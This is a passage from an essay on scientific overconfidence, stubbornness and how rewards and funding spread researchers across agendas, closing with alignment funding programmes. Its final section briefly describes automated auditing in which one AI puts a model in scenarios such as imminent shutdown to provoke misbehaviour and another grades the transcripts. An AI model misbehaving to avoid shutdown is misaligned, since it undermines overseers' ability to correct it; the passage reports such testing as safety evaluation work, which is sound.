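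Another problem is that people usually judge a scientist's confidence after learning the result. They may call the same behaviour vision in Marshall and obstinacy in Weber. Thagard described Marshall's brashness after most doctors had accepted his view, and Marshall gave his own account three years after winning the Nobel Prize. These histories mostly record only that a scientist persisted. Even if Marshall had written down in 1983 that he was 80% sure, one success couldn't show whether that was too high.

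The cases also don't show what would have happened otherwise. If Karikó had given up in 1995, someone else might have found the same modification a few years later, or nobody might have found it in time for the pandemic. Histories of heroes also tend to omit the stubborn people who opposed them, such as the gastroenterologists who kept defending the acid explanation.

A fair sample would start from a list made before the outcomes were known. Historians could take every minority hypothesis mentioned in 1950 review articles in several fields, or every application one funder received in a given year. Without knowing which ideas had succeeded, they could rate each supporter's confidence from letters and proposals, and compare it with what informed colleagues thought at the time. They would need to include people who gave up and people who persisted while admitting the odds were poor. After following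 all these people for several decades, they could count the discoveries, the wasted years and any harm to the public.

Nobody appears to have drawn such a sample. Radomski and colleagues came close to one part of it by choosing papers by subject and date instead of by who turned out to be right, and this cast doubt on a story that philosophers had repeated for years. But they counted the papers that mention an idea, not how strongly anyone believed it. They suggest looking at old funding applications, which could also identify people who wanted to work on bacteria but never got the money.

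## How committed real scientists are to their own ideas

Historical cases can't show how stubborn or overconfident most scientists are. Several researchers have instead interviewed or surveyed working scientists, or tracked what they publish, without choosing them by whether their ideas proved right. Some studies look at how firmly scientists hold a theory, some at how highly they rate their own work, and some at what they choose to work on. None measures all three in the same people.

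### Commitment to a theory

*On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research* describes Mitroff's interviews with more than 40 scientists who worked on the Apollo missions to the Moon. He interviewed each scientist four times over three years, mostly between missions, so they had new data to discuss each time. He wanted to find out whether some of them had committed to a theory about the Moon before Apollo 11 and would keep it whatever the missions found.

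When Mitroff asked the scientists which colleagues were most committed to pet theories and least likely to change their minds, they kept naming the same three people. He then had 40 scientists rate these three, two other colleagues and themselves on ten scales, such as "rigid–flexible" and "creative–unimaginative". The raters saw the three as biased and aggressive, but also as brilliant and highly creative. Colleagues also named these three most often as the outstanding scientists in the programme. Over the three years, colleagues saw virtually no change in their positions.

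This fits the idea that a community's most inventive members are also its most stubborn, but the evidence is limited to colleagues' opinions of three people. One interviewee said, "The statements you make in public are actually stronger than you believe in." He explained that people otherwise don't remember that you represent a point of view. This is close to what Fleisher calls endorsement, and suggests that other physical scientists besides William Henry Bragg have practised it. The three may therefore have had more doubts than their colleagues realised.

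The ratings may also reflect how people like to see themselves. On average, the scientists rated themselves as more flexible than any of the five colleagues they assessed, including the one they considered most typical of the programme.

Almost all of the scientists Mitroff interviewed laughed at the idea that scientists are unbiased and unemotional, and many thought scientists ought to be committed to their ideas. One said that without commitment nobody would have the energy to press on against very difficult odds. This is some evidence that people seldom work hard on ideas they doubt, although Mitroff accepted that many of the reasons scientists gave for commitment might be rationalisations. *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), an article from the same project, argues that science has two conflicting sets of norms, one impersonal and one personal.

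Experiments can test more directly whether scientists favour evidence they agree with. Jonathan Koehler published one in 1993, which the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013) summarises. He sent a description of an invented telepathy experiment to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, and about 74 parapsychologists and 39 sceptics replied. The invented experiment had either good or bad methods and either found telepathy or didn't. Both groups rated it higher when its result agreed with their beliefs. The sceptics seemed to do this more, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

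It can be reasonable to rate a study lower because its result is surprising. Suppose half of telepathy experiments are sound and half are flawed. If telepathy doesn't exist, 5% of sound experiments and 50% of flawed ones wrongly find it. If it does exist, 80% of both kinds find it. When an experiment finds telepathy, someone who gave telepathy a 1% chance beforehand should think the experiment is only about 10% likely to be sound, while someone who gave it a 90% chance should think it about 48% likely. The two can disagree about the study's quality without either of them being biased. Koehler's participants, though, could read how the experimenters had chosen the targets and kept the two people apart, so they had less need to judge the methods by the result.

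Hergovich, Schott and Burger (2010), in *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion*, reported further evidence of confirmation bias in how psychologists judge research, this time using abstracts. But a scientist could criticize a study's methods and still revise her view.

McDiarmid's (2021) doctoral dissertation, *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, measured how much psychologists revised their beliefs after seeing new evidence. The 1,096 psychologists in the analysis read about published findings and estimated the chance that each effect was real, meaning larger than trivial. Between 12 and 18 months later, they read the results of large attempts to replicate those findings and gave new estimates.

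McDiarmid compared their new estimates with those of an ideal reasoner who started from the same beliefs and trusted the replication. Suppose a psychologist's best guess for an effect is 0.25 on a standard scale, and she is 85% sure that it exceeds 0.1, the cut-off for a trivial effect. A large replication then finds an effect of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Since the replication is much more precise than her guess, an ideal reasoner in her place would lower their confidence from 85% to 27%.

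When the replications should have made people less confident, their average estimate fell from 63% to 28%, about 60% of the way to the ideal reasoner's 5%. When the replications should have made people more confident, their average estimate rose from 68% to 80%, about 40% of the way to the ideal reasoner's 97%.

Even people who gave the replications the best possible marks changed their beliefs too little. Their average belief fell to 17% when it should have reached 4%, and rose to 83% when it should have reached 98%. A psychologist who thought a replication was poor could reasonably change her belief less, but that doesn't explain these results.

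This is stubbornness as defined here, but it is mild and doesn't seem to come from defending a favourite theory. Before the replications, McDiarmid asked some of the participants how much they would revise their beliefs given various results, and they later revised them at least as much as they had predicted. When a finding failed to replicate, people who had wanted it to hold up lowered their estimates more than others did, probably because they had started higher. Among people who started from the same estimate, those who wanted the finding to hold up ended slightly higher. People who scored higher on a test of intellectual humility revised a little more in the right direction, which is some of the psychological evidence that had been missing from the case for humility.

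The participants were mostly judging other people's findings, which they may never have worked on, so the study doesn't show how quickly scientists change their minds about their own theories. Mitroff's three scientists were defending their own theories, and their colleagues thought they hadn't changed their minds at all. The two studies are compatible if most scientists in a field revise their views somewhat too slowly and a few hardly revise them. Such a field would be closer to the case of the lone enthusiast than to Zollman's uniformly stubborn communities, but nobody has measured both kinds of scientists in one field.

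### Overrating one's own work

The clearest evidence that scientists are overconfident comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked everyone who submitted a paper in 2021 to estimate the chance that the conference would accept it. They told the authors that NeurIPS had accepted about 21% of papers over the previous four years, and received 9,907 estimates covering 6,278 papers.

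Authors' median estimate of their paper's chance of acceptance was 70%, but the conference accepted 25.8% of papers that year. More than 5% of the estimates were 100%. Authors who put their chances at 35% or less were fairly well calibrated. Above 35%, the estimates had no relation to the results, so papers whose authors were nearly certain of acceptance were accepted no more often than papers whose authors thought the odds were even.

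More experienced authors predicted acceptance only slightly better. Rastogi and colleagues scored each estimate by squaring its distance from the outcome, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, so a lower score is better. Authors senior enough to oversee other reviewers averaged 0.33, and those the conference had invited as ordinary reviewers averaged 0.36. Even the senior group would have done better by giving every paper a 25% chance, roughly the acceptance rate, which would have scored about 0.19.

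These authors overestimated their chances, and they probably also overrated themselves relative to others. They knew that the conference rejects most papers, so an author who expects a 70% chance of acceptance must think her paper is much better than the average submission. Moore and Healy's pattern for hard tasks would predict that authors underrate themselves relative to others. Scientists may therefore be less modest about their papers than quiz-takers are about trivia, which makes it more plausible that some would pursue an idea alone.

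Authors gave only 27% of the possible responses, and some may have exaggerated in case a reviewer saw their answers, despite assurances of privacy. Reviewing is also hard to predict. When two committees judged the same papers that year, they reached different decisions on 23% of them. Co-authors who ranked the same two joint papers disagreed about which was better in 32% of cases. But unpredictable reviewing doesn't justify a median estimate of 70%, because it is a reason to give estimates near the acceptance rate.

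A scientist's estimate of her paper's chance of acceptance is also weak evidence of her faith in her research agenda, because she may expect reviewers to like the paper for taking a popular approach.

Scientists overrate their conduct as well as their papers. In *Bounded research ethicality*, Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024) invited 33,290 researchers at Swedish universities to take a survey, and 11,050 responded. The survey listed rules of good research practice, such as reporting methods openly and telling the truth about one's research, and asked people how well they followed such rules compared with others in their field. About 44% said they did so more than their colleagues, 55% said about the same and fewer than 1% said less. The gap appeared in every broad field, and was largest in medicine and smallest in the humanities.

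Lindkvist and colleagues conclude that researchers hold inflated views of themselves. Their figures don't strictly prove this, because everyone's self-rating could be right if 44% of researchers really were more careful than the middle of their field, 55% were about as careful and 1% were less careful. It would be surprising, though, if almost nobody fell below the middle. The people who answered may also be more careful than those who didn't.

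*The Researchers' View of Scientific Rigor* surveyed scientists who experiment on live animals and compared what they said about their latest papers with what reviews of the published literature had found. Of these scientists, 44% said they had reported assigning animals to groups at random, but only 27% of published papers report this. For calculating in advance how many animals an experiment needs, the figures were 18% and 0.5%. Here too, unusually careful scientists may have been more likely to respond, but that effect would have to be very strong to explain the second gap.

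If a stubborn scientist is sure that she is more careful than her colleagues, she has less reason to double-check her own results, so her reports could be less reliable. But overconfidence about one's conduct won't make anyone explore a new agenda.

### How often scientists take risks

If overconfidence pushed scientists strongly towards neglected ideas, we might expect them to take many risks. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), an early version of an article published in 2015, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans studied what researchers in biomedical chemistry chose to work on. They mapped chemical knowledge as a network and sorted research by how it changed the network. Conservative projects look further into chemicals and relationships already studied, while riskier ones bring in a new chemical or explore a new relationship between chemicals.

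Risky strategies were less common than conservative ones. The mix barely changed even though chemical knowledge grew enormously, giving researchers many more new relationships to explore. Foster and colleagues also found that other scientists were more likely to ignore risky work, but that such work was more likely to achieve high impact and recognition.

*Unpacking the Essential Tension of Knowledge Recombination* (2023) takes from this research the explanation that scientists play safe because the rewards of innovative work don't make up for the greater chance of rejection. Suppose a conservative project has an 80% chance of producing a paper that gets 10 citations, and a risky project has a 20% chance of producing one that gets 35. The conservative project averages eight citations and the risky one seven, so a calibrated scientist who wants citations should choose the conservative project,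 even if her field would learn more from the other.

Scientists may also do worse when they change direction. A 2025 article in *Nature* by Ryan Hill and colleagues calls this "the pivot penalty". A researcher who stays with her topic may therefore have judged correctly that she would do worse elsewhere. Someone who looked only at her publications couldn't distinguish this from stubbornness or overconfidence.

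### Age, eminence and new ideas

Max Planck's remark that old theories disappear because their defenders die implies that older scientists resist new ideas. In 1978 David Hull and two colleagues tested this by studying scientists' acceptance of Darwin's theory of evolution. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) reports that neither that study nor two later ones on other scientific changes gave much support to the idea that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than newcomers do.

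Azoulay and colleagues suspected that this was because revolutions are hard for anyone to resist, and that senior scientists have more influence over ordinary research. They identified 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. For each scientist, they used the wording and keywords of papers to find the small subfields in which the scientist had recently worked, and compared these with similar subfields whose leading scientist had not died.

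After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have. Other scientists published about 9% more, and after five years their extra papers fully made up for the collaborators' decline. These other scientists published about 38% more papers that ended up in the most-cited 1%, while their output of rarely cited papers didn't clearly change.

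Most of these newcomers had done little or no earlier work in the subfield. They worked on its central questions but drew more on ideas from outside it and on newer research. Their papers typically added new ideas without overturning what the star had established.

The stars seldom kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that assess grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. Outsiders may instead have been reluctant to challenge an eminent scientist. Outsiders' output rose by about 13% after the death of a more highly cited star and by about 4% after the death of a less cited one. It also seemed to rise less in close-knit subfields, although those differences could be due to chance.

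An earlier version of the paper concluded that stars "tend to hold on to their exalted position a bit too long." Azoulay and colleagues had no data on what the stars believed, so this doesn't show that the stars were overconfident. A well-calibrated scientist could discourage outsiders just by being very good. Highly cited papers also aren't always correct, so the new work may have been more popular without being closer to the truth.

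Even so, the fall in collaborators' output suggests that a line of research can depend heavily on one person, as defenders of the lone enthusiast would expect. The rise in other people's output suggests that such a person can also narrow what a field explores. The scientists studied were leaders of established subfields, and their influence may have been useful when those subfields were new. A champion who helps a community by keeping a neglected agenda alive could later harm it by dominating its field.

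### Whether overconfident scientists choose unusual projects

Overconfidence widens exploration only if it leads scientists to choose unusual projects or to stay with them. The best hint that it might comes from Mitroff's interviews, in which the most committed scientists were also the most speculative. But one interviewee suggested that the bold idea comes first, and that scientists are more likely to become attached to bolder ideas. If so, commitment could explain why scientists persist with unusual projects but not why they chose them.

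The other studies suggest that much overconfidence concerns conventional work. The NeurIPS authors overrated their chances by a wide margin, and most of them were probably not doing anything unusual. If chemists are similarly overconfident, most of the overconfident ones are working on safe projects, because risky projects are rare in chemistry. Overconfidence could still lead some scientists to take on risky projects, which might be even rarer if everyone were calibrated.

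The form of a scientist's optimism also affects which project she chooses. Of the two projects, the conservative one has an average reward of eight citations and the risky one seven. If she overestimates both chances of success by a quarter, she will expect 10 citations from the conservative project and 8.75 from the risky one, so she will still choose the conservative one. If she instead adds ten percentage points to each chance, she will expect 9 and 10.5, and will choose the risky one. Optimism about both projects can therefore lead to either choice, which may be why laboratory results on overconfidence and innovation depend on the kind of overconfidence.

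Researchers could start with the NeurIPS estimates by scoring how unusual each paper was, as Foster and colleagues did for chemistry, and checking whether authors gave unusual papers higher chances of acceptance. They would need to compare the estimates themselves, rather than the gap between estimates and acceptance rates. Suppose reviewers accept 30% of conventional papers and 15% of unusual ones, and both groups of authors estimate a 70% chance of acceptance. The second group would look more overconfident, even though it was no more hopeful than the first.

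Even a clear link wouldn't show that overconfidence came first, since people may grow fonder of an idea as they work on it. A better study would recruit doctoral students before they choose a topic and ask them to estimate how likely several projects are to succeed, some conventional and some unusual. The researchers would then tell a random half of the students how often similar projects had succeeded. After the students chose their projects, experts who didn't know which students had received this information would judge how unusual each project was.

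If the informed students chose safer projects than the others, overconfidence had been leading students towards unusual work. If they lowered their estimates but chose the same kinds of project, overconfidence had made little difference to their choices. They might even choose more unusual projects, which would mean overconfidence had been keeping students on conventional ones. The researchers would also need to follow both groups for several years, because students who know the odds might start equally unusual projects but abandon them sooner.

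## Incentives and funding that spread calibrated researchers across agendas

If overconfidence helps a scientific community by drawing researchers to neglected agendas, rewards for joining those agendas might do the same without the false beliefs. Kitcher proposed this in his article about the chemists who all chose crystallography. He imagined chemists in a neighbouring country who were "ruthless egoists" and cared only about winning a prize for finding the molecule's structure. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so an egoist considers how many rivals she would have and may choose model-building because few people are doing it.

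### Eleven researchers and one prize

Suppose 11 researchers can each work on agenda A or agenda B, and at most one of the two can succeed. With n people, A's chance of success is 0.6(1 − 0.5^n). With m people, B's is 0.3(1 − 0.5^m). Each person who joins an agenda halves the gap between its chance of success and its upper limit, which is 60% for A and 30% for B. The researchers know these figures, and each wants to maximize her own chance of winning the prize.

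| Researchers on A and B | Group's chance of success | Chance of the prize for each person on A | Chance of the prize for each person on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 0 | 60.0% | 5.5% | – |
| 10 and 1 | 74.9% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| 9 and 2 | 82.4% | 6.7% | 11.3% |
| 8 and 3 | 86.0% | 7.5% | 8.8% |
| 7 and 4 | 87.7% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| 6 and 5 | 88.1% | 9.8% | 5.8% |

When everyone is on A, a researcher who moves to B raises her chance of winning the prize from 5.5% to 15%. A second and a third also gain by moving, but a fourth would lower her chance from 7.5% to 7.0%, so the group settles with eight on A and three on B. Its chance of success is then 86%, close to the 88% it would have with the best split, six and five. If the only person on B were someone who had joined because she overrated it, the group's chance would be 75%, so the prize helps more, and it doesn't require anyone to be miscalibrated.

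Science already has a reward of this kind. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, and others get almost nothing, however close they were. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains the rule as a way to divide effort among research programmes. He argues that it works best where a second success adds little to the first. For example, finding a molecule's structure again adds little once it is known, so it makes sense to reward people for finding it first and not for effort or talent.

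Equal sharing produces a slightly worse split than the best one because it rewards researchers for being on the successful agenda, regardless of how much they contributed. With eight people on A and three on B, the eighth person on A adds only 0.2 percentage points to the group's chance of success. She would add 1.9 points on B, but moving would reduce her own chance of the prize. If credit matched what each researcher added, the group would settle at six on A and five on B.

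### What the example takes for granted

The most demanding assumption is that the researchers know the chances. Kitcher accepted that real scientists don't have exact figures, but thought they often have a rough sense that too many people are using a method. Rough knowledge is enough if the errors are small. But if B's limit is 30% and all 11 researchers believe it is 10%, each will expect a 5.0% chance of the prize from moving to B and 5.5% from staying on A, so nobody will move. Someone who put the limit at 30% would look overconfident to her colleagues, although she would be the only calibrated one. Someone who put it at 50% would be just as useful. A field whose members share a mistake therefore still needs people with unusual opinions, even if it offers prizes.

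The example also assumes that one person working alone can make a good start on B. Kitcher considered agendas that achieve very little until enough people join, and found that a large community of egoists can get stuck with everyone on A. Suppose there are 110 researchers and the limits are still 60% and 30%, but each agenda needs 30 people to reach its limit. By Kitcher's formula, a researcher who moves to B alone has about a 0.1% chance of the prize, compared with 0.55% if she stays. If the head of a laboratory moves with six staff, each of the seven has a 0.59% chance. Others then gain by following them, until both agendas have all the people they need and the community's chance of success rises from 60% to 90%. Kitcher concluded that a science can benefit from laboratory directors who can take their staff with them.

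Credit also has to reach the right person. In 1935 the philosopher Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's argument that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics. Hardly anyone noticed, and the credit went to John Bell, who found the same flaw in 1964. Rubin and Schneider use this case in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (2021) to argue that credit depends on how news of a discovery spreads.

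In one simulation of networks of 100 scientists, two people independently make the same discovery. Everyone else credits the discoverer whose news reaches them first, and a discoverer wins the prestige if two-thirds of the network credits her. When scientists from a group that had entered the field early competed with scientists from a later group, the early entrants won 42% of the contests, lost 17%, and tied the rest. The two groups were equally good at research, but the early group had more contacts.

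Rubin and Schneider then let new scientists choose between two research programmes based partly on how often people like themselves had recently received credit in each. The community started with the best division, 70 people on one programme and 30 on the other, but quickly drifted away from it. The prospect of credit gives a newcomer less reason to join a neglected agenda if she expects others to overlook her work, unless she thinks she would get noticed more easily there.

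Kitcher's and Strevens's defence of the reward system also assumes that findings replicate, as Romero argues in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017). The priority rule discourages people from checking this, since someone who repeats an experiment can't be the first to report its result. In the example with 11 researchers, a false success on A would win the prize and probably end the work on B.

### Why too little exploration may remain

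A researcher who joins B for the prize is rewarded if B works. If B fails, her colleagues learn that they can stop worrying about it, but they seldom reward her for this. Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) examine this problem in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*. They question the common belief that scientists do best when institutions leave them alone, and argue that scientists left to themselves will explore less than is best for the community.

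Researchers can leave an unpopular method untested for the same reason that nobody checks the idea in Wei Dai's example. Suppose a researcher gives up the equivalent of one good paper to spend a year testing such a method, and the results are worth a third of a paper to each of 11 people, including her. The total benefit is more than three papers, but she ends up two-thirds of a paper worse off. She would prefer a colleague to run the test, and so would everyone else. Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that encouraging risky and unpopular work can help, and they see a role for institutions such as funding bodies.

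Real credit also differs from Kitcher's prize because most researchers will never solve the main problem in their field and build their careers on citations instead. *A theory of citations* (Olszewski, 2017) models researchers who try to maximise how often later papers cite them, and finds that they put too much effort into popular topics. Competition makes a prize less attractive, but a popular topic draws researchers in because it has more people to cite them. The distortion in the model is smaller when citations in higher-ranked journals, or in papers written much later, count for more.

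In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens studies how the priority rule can fail. He considers several possible causes of herding, where one programme ends up with far more researchers than it should have. Credit for being first can send calibrated researchers to an agenda that is less likely to succeed, but whether it sends enough of them depends on the field.

### Using funding instead of vice

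*How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) compares funding with other ways of keeping research varied. It starts from a simple rule for bandit problems, which is to usually choose the option with the best record but try another with a small probability. A community could follow this rule without anyone holding an unusual opinion if every scientist occasionally tested an alternative, or if a few laboratories did so all the time and reported what they found.

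Scientists choose their own topics, so nobody can simply assign them to different theories. But a funder can come close by giving most of its money to the favoured theory and reserving smaller amounts for others. In fields where expensive equipment makes it costly to change direction, Wu and O'Connor suggest protecting the laboratories that already work on unpopular theories.

Wu and O'Connor prefer this to relying on stubbornness or confirmation bias, because too much of either can split a community and nobody knows how to give scientists the right amount. Stubborn scientists who reject a consensus can also damage public trust in science. Wu and O'Connor don't recommend a campaign against bias, because removing it might reduce variety, but they think encouraging it would be risky.

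They also oppose general limits on communication, but think limits can be useful in particular projects. The four teams that produced the first image of a black hole with the Event Horizon Telescope worked separately, using different methods, before comparing results. Their images were similar, and this agreement was stronger evidence because the teams had not influenced one another. The project could plan when this independence began and ended, which isn't possible when independence comes from a researcher's stubbornness.

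A funder can likewise increase or cut the money for an unpopular agenda as results come in. Wu and O'Connor are less sure how much money to reserve for such agendas. If theories are like slot machines, a funder needs to support a worse-looking theory only until the evidence shows that it is worse. But a drug that fails alone may work very well with another treatment, and a funder who stopped at the first clear failure would never learn this. People at the frontier of a field often can't tell which situation they are in. Keeping research varied also has ethical limits, since doctors should not give patients a treatment they believe is inferior for that purpose alone.

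### Paying for the extra risk

Someone who takes a job on an unpopular agenda is less likely to make a discovery, and Wu and O'Connor argue that it may be fair to compensate her. In the example with 11 researchers, suppose the prize is worth $1 million to its winner, and a funder wants to move the group from eight on A and three on B to six on A and five on B. After the move, each person on B has a 5.8% chance of the prize but would have an 8.5% chance if she switched to A. The funder would have to pay each of the five about $27,000 to stay, or $135,000 in total.

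This raises the group's chance of success by only 2.1 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if success is worth more than about $6.4 million to the funder. Getting the first person onto B raises the chance by 15 points, if she wouldn't already have gone there for the credit. A funder with limited money should therefore look for agendas that nobody is working on before fine-tuning the balance between agendas that already have a few people.

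The drawback of paying researchers regardless of results is that a funder often can't distinguish a risky project that failed from one on which nobody worked very hard. The priority rule avoids this problem by rewarding only success, but this also discourages risky work. A salary combined with the usual credit for success would give researchers some protection against failure and still leave them a reason to work hard.

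### Evidence on long grants

The best-known evidence that funding changes what scientists try comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011). The paper compares biomedical scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, with scientists who had won prizes early in their careers and had grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI gives its investigators long, flexible support and tolerates early failure, whereas the NIH mostly funds specific projects.

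After statistical adjustment for earlier differences, the HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers with fewer citations than anything they had written before their appointment. Their papers used more novel keywords, and a wider range of journals cited them. One would expect more hits, more flops and newer topics from people taking greater risks. Greater ability or resources alone would explain the hits more easily than the flops.

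The blog Nintil gives several reasons to doubt the size of the effect. HHMI chooses people who have already done outstanding work, so its 73 investigators differed from the 393 scientists in the comparison group. Before their appointment, they had 2.3 times as many papers in the top 1%, on average. By the end of their careers they had 2.7 times as many, a much smaller change than the headline figure suggests. The adjustments can account only for differences that appear in the data, and HHMI's judges may have noticed promise that the data don't show. The investigators were also appointed between 1993 and 1995, and Nintil doubts that the results describe either funder today.

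The study compared whole packages of support, so any part of HHMI's might have encouraged risk, whether the longer funding, the greater freedom, the prestige or the two years of money for people who lost their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues also did not measure the scientists' confidence, so the appointment could have made them more optimistic as well as more secure. But HHMI didn't have to look for overconfident people or persuade anyone that a project was more likely to work than it was. If even a third of the effect is real, security can make scientists more adventurous.

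Long-term funding can also tie up money in unproductive work. Nintil describes a model in which a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and stopping the unpromising ones early. Nintil objects that the model takes the list of projects as given. Researchers who expect a funder to stop them after two years won't propose anything that needs six. A funder might do better to promise support for a fixed period, long enough for the agenda to produce a result that outsiders could check, and then decide whether to renew it.

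### Evidence on lotteries

Reviewers tend to prefer proposals that look safe and familiar, so a funder who wants variety may not get it by asking them to pick the best. Some funders now use reviewers to reject weak proposals and then choose at random among the rest. Wu and O'Connor think this suits problems where accuracy matters more than speed and where experts disagree about which ideas are promising. They also suggest weighted lotteries, which give favoured approaches better odds but still give the others a chance.

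The Health Research Council of New Zealand began drawing lots among shortlisted applications in 2013. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used this lottery as a randomised trial, since only luck separated the winners from the losers. They followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Their study measured how winning a grant affects a researcher's output, not whether a lottery funds more unusual work than reviewers would.

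The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has run a larger trial since 2022. Its fellows check whether applications for grants of up to £10,000 are good enough, and a lottery decides among those that are. The Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) suggested that award-holders might become more diverse in ethnicity and institution. After four rounds, Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reported that many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning, and that rejected applicants were more accepting of the outcome. The Academy later extended the trial, and counted award-holders at 112 institutions by the end of January 2025.

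Thomas, Barnett and Emond, in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation …*, also found that applications rose overall, and most among Asian and British Asian scholars. So the lottery seems to have changed who applies. If people with different backgrounds bring different ideas, as Wu and O'Connor expect, this could widen exploration. But these results describe the applicants and award-holders, and don't show whether the projects were more unusual or led to more discoveries.

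A lottery also does little for an agenda that hardly anyone proposes to work on. If a funder has ten grants for 40 acceptable proposals, and only one of those proposals concerns agenda B, it has a one-in-four chance of being funded. It may not reach the draw, because the reviewers who dislike B also decide which proposals are acceptable. Reserving one grant for B would be more reliable, if someone at the funder knows that B exists and is neglected.

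### When funders make the same mistake

The main objection to relying on funders is that a community with one dominant funder depends on that funder's judgement, and every researcher who needs its money has a reason to share its views or appear to. In the example where everyone puts B's limit at 10% when it is 30%, a funder who agrees with them will see little reason to pay for B. Katalin Karikó had this problem with messenger RNA. Having several funders helps only if they make different mistakes, and they may make the same ones if they consult the same experts.

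A funder can reduce this danger even if it can't identify its own errors. It can support some agendas because few people work on them, even if its advisers think those agendas will probably fail. It can also let individual advisers choose projects instead of averaging their scores. Suppose three advisers give one proposal 9, 2 and 2 out of 10 and another 5, 5 and 5. The second has the higher average, but only the first has an adviser who thinks it is excellent. If each adviser could spend part of the budget, the first proposal might be funded. The funded projects would then reflect the advisers' different opinions, though an overconfident adviser could waste her share.

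Another objection is that researchers may work half-heartedly on an agenda somebody else chose. Funders rarely have to assign work, because they can advertise funding for agenda B and see who applies. Some applicants will like its methods or have the right training, and others may endorse it without believing in it, like Fleisher's entomologist. Half-hearted work would still produce much of the benefit unless the agenda needs total commitment.

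But the people who apply for money to work on B tend to be the ones who think most highly of it. If 100 researchers make independent errors about B's chances, the five most eager to work on it will probably overrate it, even if the 100 are right on average. A funder who reserves money for unpopular agendas may therefore recruit overconfident people without meaning to. These people may still explore B well, but their overconfidence is a reason to have someone else judge whether B is succeeding.

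### How alignment funders divide their money

Several large programmes paid for alignment research in 2025 and 2026. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker later renamed Coefficient Giving, opened a $40 million call for technical AI safety research and listed 21 areas it wanted to support. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and invited proposals from fields such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. By February 2026 the programme had grown to £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects.

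Both programmes encourage variety by telling researchers that money is available for many kinds of work. But a list of topics doesn't reserve money for the least popular ones. If proposals on all 21 topics compete for the same money, reviewers can still give most of it to the topics they already favour. Inviting people from other fields may do more, since a complexity theorist is unlikely to propose work that is already popular in alignment.

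The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, comes closer to letting advisers choose for themselves. Several recommenders separately estimate how valuable each additional sum would be to each applicant, and a computer program then lets them take turns allocating the money. The fund says it designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that all of them find acceptable. An unpopular agenda then needs one well-informed supporter among the recommenders, so its researchers don't have to exaggerate its chances to a whole committee. This produces variety only if the recommenders have different views.

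These funders control only part of the field, because AI companies employ many of the people who work on iterative alignment, its largest agenda. A funder should consider how the whole field is divided, not only its own grants. Suppose companies pay eight of the 11 researchers to work on A, and a charity can pay the other three. If the charity divides its money in proportion to the agendas' prospects, with two people on A and one on B, the group has a 75% chance of success. If it puts all three on B, the chance is 86%, although the charity's own portfolio would look badly unbalanced and most of its grants would probably fail.

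To plan like this, a funder has to know what the companies are doing. Wu and O'Connor recommend requiring industry to share its research, perhaps after a delay, because companies can learn from public science while keeping their own results private. In alignment, a charity could fund an approach that had already failed at a company that didn't publish the result, or could think an agenda is more neglected than it is because a company hasn't published its success.

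Competition for credit is unlikely to spread alignment researchers across agendas without help from funders. In Kitcher's model, self-interested researchers spread out because they expect someone to win a prize for a recognisable solution. Alignment researchers have no such prize, and can gain jobs and citations by joining the agendas that already have the most people. Money reserved for neglected agendas is therefore more important in alignment than in a field where a solution would be easy to recognise. Funders could also test their methods, for example by drawing lots among proposals that narrowly pass or fail review, or by giving some randomly chosen winners four years of support instead of two. Evaluators who didn't know which group a project belonged to could then judge how unusual it was. With a few dozen grants per round, one funder would need several rounds or a partner to detect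 anything but a large effect.

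## Slow and weak feedback in alignment research

Paying people to work on a neglected agenda helps only if someone can later tell whether the agenda works. This is easy in Zollman's simulations, where results arrive often, success is obvious, colleagues see one another's results, mistakes take little effort to correct, and there is plenty of time to agree. These assumptions are reasonable for some alignment research but badly wrong for the rest.

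### Research with and without quick tests

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge some work mainly by whether a number went up, as is often the case when companies try to make AI more capable. In ordinary experimental science, people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, they can do little except think about whether an argument is right, and they have a poorer record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith thinks that a lot of alignment research resembles ordinary science, but that some of it is conceptual.

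Changes to how companies train current models are among the quickest alignment ideas to test. Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* describes Anthropic's use of automated auditing. One AI system puts a model in a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get it to misbehave, and another judges the transcript. On this measure, Anthropic's models improved a lot between May and November 2025. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best available. A researcher who is overconfident about a new training method could probably find out within weeks that it didn't work.

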